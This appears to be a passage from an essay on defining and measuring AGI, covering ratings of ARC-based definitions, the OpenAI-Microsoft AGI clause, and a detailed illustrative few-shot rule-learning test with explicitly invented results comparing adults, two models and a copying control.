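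Aguilera Briones rates Chollet's definition, with the ARC-AGI tests as its practical form, high on agreement, breadth and comparison group. It gets a partial rating on goals, because it doesn't specify whether doing what a prompt asks is enough, and on stability, because version 2 of the tests was so much harder that its scores can't be compared with version 1's. Only a definition based on standard tests of human mental abilities rates as highly.

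The high rating for the comparison group seems generous. Aguilera Briones describes the group as ordinary people facing a new puzzle, but ordinary people's results on the same ARC puzzles range from 48% to 99%, depending on the counting method. By the paper's own rules, a group that needs further specification should get a partial rating. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and assigned every rating alone, and says independent evaluators still need to test whether they would agree.

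The paper applies these definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks. Systems scored low in the 2025 ARC competition, so the learning-efficiency approach did not support that claim. Aguilera Briones limits this conclusion to evidence from 2024 and 2025. Later ARC results have made it out of date, but the criteria are still useful.

ARC Prize's treatment of version 3 is a reasonable model for revising a test. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the changes to the human baseline and the cap on level scores to 14 April, and lists the games that changed. ARC Prize explained its reasons publicly and reported that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. No model was close to passing at the time, so the change could not have been a response to a pass.

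The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows what can happen when the people who apply a definition have money at stake. According to Aguilera Briones, public reports suggest that OpenAI originally had the initial say on whether it had built AGI, a decision that affected Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they stopped tying their remaining payments to technological milestones, and they have not said why.

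### Two systems alike except for the ingredient

The best evidence about an ingredient would come from comparing two systems that differ only in whether they have it. Developers would train both on the same data, with the same number of weights and the same computing power, and give the proposed mechanism to only one. If that system learned from fewer examples, the mechanism would be the likely reason.

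Frontier models don't come in such pairs, because a company typically changes the data, size and training at once. Training a second frontier model just as a control would be extremely expensive. For concept construction, developers wouldn't know what to add to one system and leave out of the other. Examiners can hold a frontier model's weights fixed and change the software around them, as ARC Prize did when it ran Astra with two harnesses. This isolates the effect of the software, but any capacity stored in the weights is present in both runs.

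Small networks make it practical to train proper pairs. The orbit experiments came close, since the researchers could vary how many past positions a network received and see how that changed what it learned. The comparison needs several pairs, because two networks of the same design can differ by chance. Suppose a mechanism raises scores from 60% to 70% on average, while repeated runs of either design have a standard deviation of 5 points. With one network of each kind, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so an observed 10-point improvement could easily be luck. With ten of each, the standard error is about 2 points. The researchers also have to tune both designs equally carefully, or the new one may score higher only because they tuned it more.

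An experiment on small networks can show that a mechanism helps under those conditions, but not that a frontier model lacks it or would benefit from it. Repeating the experiment at several sizes gives some indication of whether larger models would benefit. If the advantage is 20 points with 10 million weights, 12 with 100 million and 7 with a billion, scale may eventually replace the mechanism, as Amodei would expect. A constant advantage of 20 points would support the view that something is missing. Either trend could still change in much larger networks.

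### A complete test, as an illustration

The following test is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It tests the believer's claim, which the sceptic disputes, that a frontier model can learn an unfamiliar rule from worked examples alone, using no more of them than an educated adult needs, and can then use the rule in ways the examples don't show.

A computer program creates 240 imaginary machines that change strings of ten letters, using only K, M and T. Each machine performs two steps, and each step has a condition and a change. With 40 possible conditions and 40 possible changes, there are 1,600 possible steps and 2.56 million ordered pairs of steps. Here are two examples from one machine:

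```
K M T M M T K T M T  →  T M T K T M M T T K
M K K T K M K M K K  →  T K K T K T K T K K
```

First, every M next to a K becomes a T. Then, if the string has more Ts than Ks, it reverses. The learner sees only the examples and has to work out the rule.

The sceptic objects that a developer could generate millions of similar machines for a model to practise on. The examiner therefore keeps the conditions and changes secret until the first official run, and writes new ones for later runs. The believer objects that a model could be poor at letter puzzles and still learn a trade quickly. This is true, and it limits what a failure can show.

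To check for earlier exposure, the examiner asks the model the test questions with no examples, and then with 64 examples from the wrong machine. Both scores should be close to zero. The sceptic points out that this would catch leaked answers but not practice on similar puzzles. The believer replies that people have done puzzles too. The examiner can't remove the model's practice or the people's, but can ask the developer to disclose any training on such puzzles and ask the people about their programming experience.

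A representative sample of 960 adults with an upper secondary education learn three machines each, so 12 people learn each machine. The model also learns each machine 12 times, in a new session each time. The people and the model see the same examples in the same order. They can take notes and look back, but they can't run code. Beforehand, they also apply a few rules that the examiner states in words, which shows how many mistakes come from carelessness. People earn a bonus for each correct answer and can't skip a machine.

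The believer complains that the ban on code handicaps a system that normally uses it. But few of the adults could program, so allowing code would make the comparison less equal. The sceptic objects that a model allowed 200,000 tokens per machine can try far more candidate rules than a person can. The examiner repeats the test with 20,000 tokens to see how much that matters.

After 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples, each learner predicts the output for five new strings. The learner gets no feedback on these predictions, since that would supply extra examples. One example usually can't settle the rule even for a perfect learner, because identifying one of 2.56 million rules takes about 21 bits of information and a ten-letter output carries at most 16. The score after one example is therefore reported but doesn't count towards passing. The believer dislikes marking a whole answer wrong for one wrong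 letter, so the examiner also publishes the share of correct letters. The sceptic notes that, unlike models, people get tired, which favours the model at 64 examples. Rest breaks reduce this advantage but don't eliminate it.

After the last example, the learner answers transfer questions, which include applying the rule to strings of 20 letters and finding an input that would produce a given output. Finally, the learner sees a row of red, green and blue lamps that follows the same rule, and gets two examples to work out which colour stands for which letter. The believer objects that long strings test care as much as understanding, so the examiner includes some equally long strings when testing whether learners can apply a stated rule. The sceptic objects that the lamps are only letters in another form. The examiner has to accept that and limit the claim to rows of symbols.

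The control is a program that finds the stored example most similar to each question and copies its changes. It cannot infer a rule, so a good score would mean the test is flawed. If the strings had six letters, there would be only 729 of them, and after 64 examples about two-thirds of new questions would differ from a stored example by a single letter. The control could then often answer correctly by copying. With ten letters, that share falls to about 2%.

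The believer says that beating such a simple program proves little. The sceptic's more serious objection is that a program with the secret list of steps could try all 2.56 million pairs and pass without learning as people do. A model that had practised on similar steps might do something comparable. The believer answers that searching for a rule that fits the examples is a way of learning, and that the method doesn't matter in a functional test. Keeping the list secret makes it harder to pass by searching but can't rule it out.

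Finally, the examiner sets the pass condition. The model's average must be no more than 5 percentage points below the adults' average at 4, 16 and 64 examples and on the transfer questions. To allow for chance, the whole 95% confidence interval for each difference (model minus adults) must lie above −5 points. If this difference has a standard deviation of 15 points across the 240 machines, each interval extends about 2 points either side of the average difference. The run doesn't count if the control scores above 10% at any stage.

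The examiner deposits the machines, the marking program and the analysis plan with an independent body before testing any model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI evaluations, also includes a pilot, rules for revisions, and checks on whether a model can detect that it is being tested. If someone later finds a marking error, the examiner rescores every system and publishes both sets of results. Any other change creates a new version of the test and leaves the old verdicts unchanged.

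The believer objects that many of the adults would fail this condition, and the sceptic that the 5-point margin lets a slightly worse learner pass. Both objections are fair, so the examiner publishes the full curves and the share of adults each model outperformed.

### What a pass and a failure would justify

Suppose the test produces these invented results:

| Learner | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples | Transfer |
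|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 8% | 38% | 61% | 74% | 52% |
| Model A | 7% | 41% | 72% | 90% | 55% |
| Model B | 5% | 27% | 70% | 93% | 31% |
| Control | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Model A passes, which would disprove the claim that a frontier model always needs more examples than people to learn a new rule, at least for rules about rows of symbols. The result would not show that model A would remember the rule a week later, that it can invent a concept nobody has shown it, or that its original training used data efficiently.

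The believer and the sceptic may still disagree about whether model A has a broader human-like capacity. Suppose both start out 50% confident that it does, and both expect 80% of systems with the capacity to pass the test. If the believer expects 10% of systems without the capacity to pass, model A's pass should raise the believer's confidence to 89%. If the sceptic expects 50% of those systems to pass, because they may have practised, the sceptic's confidence should rise to only 62%.

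Model B fails, although it has the highest score at 64 examples. An examiner who tested only there would have declared it better than people. Model B's low score at 4 examples suggests that it needs more data to find a rule, and its low transfer score suggests that it often learns something narrower than the rule. If it also makes many mistakes when the examiner states the rule in words, errors in applying rules could explain part of both low scores. If it applies stated rules almost perfectly, its failure is good evidence that it learns these rules less efficiently than educated adults. The failure still wouldn't show which mechanism it lacks, or that a larger model of the same design would fail too.
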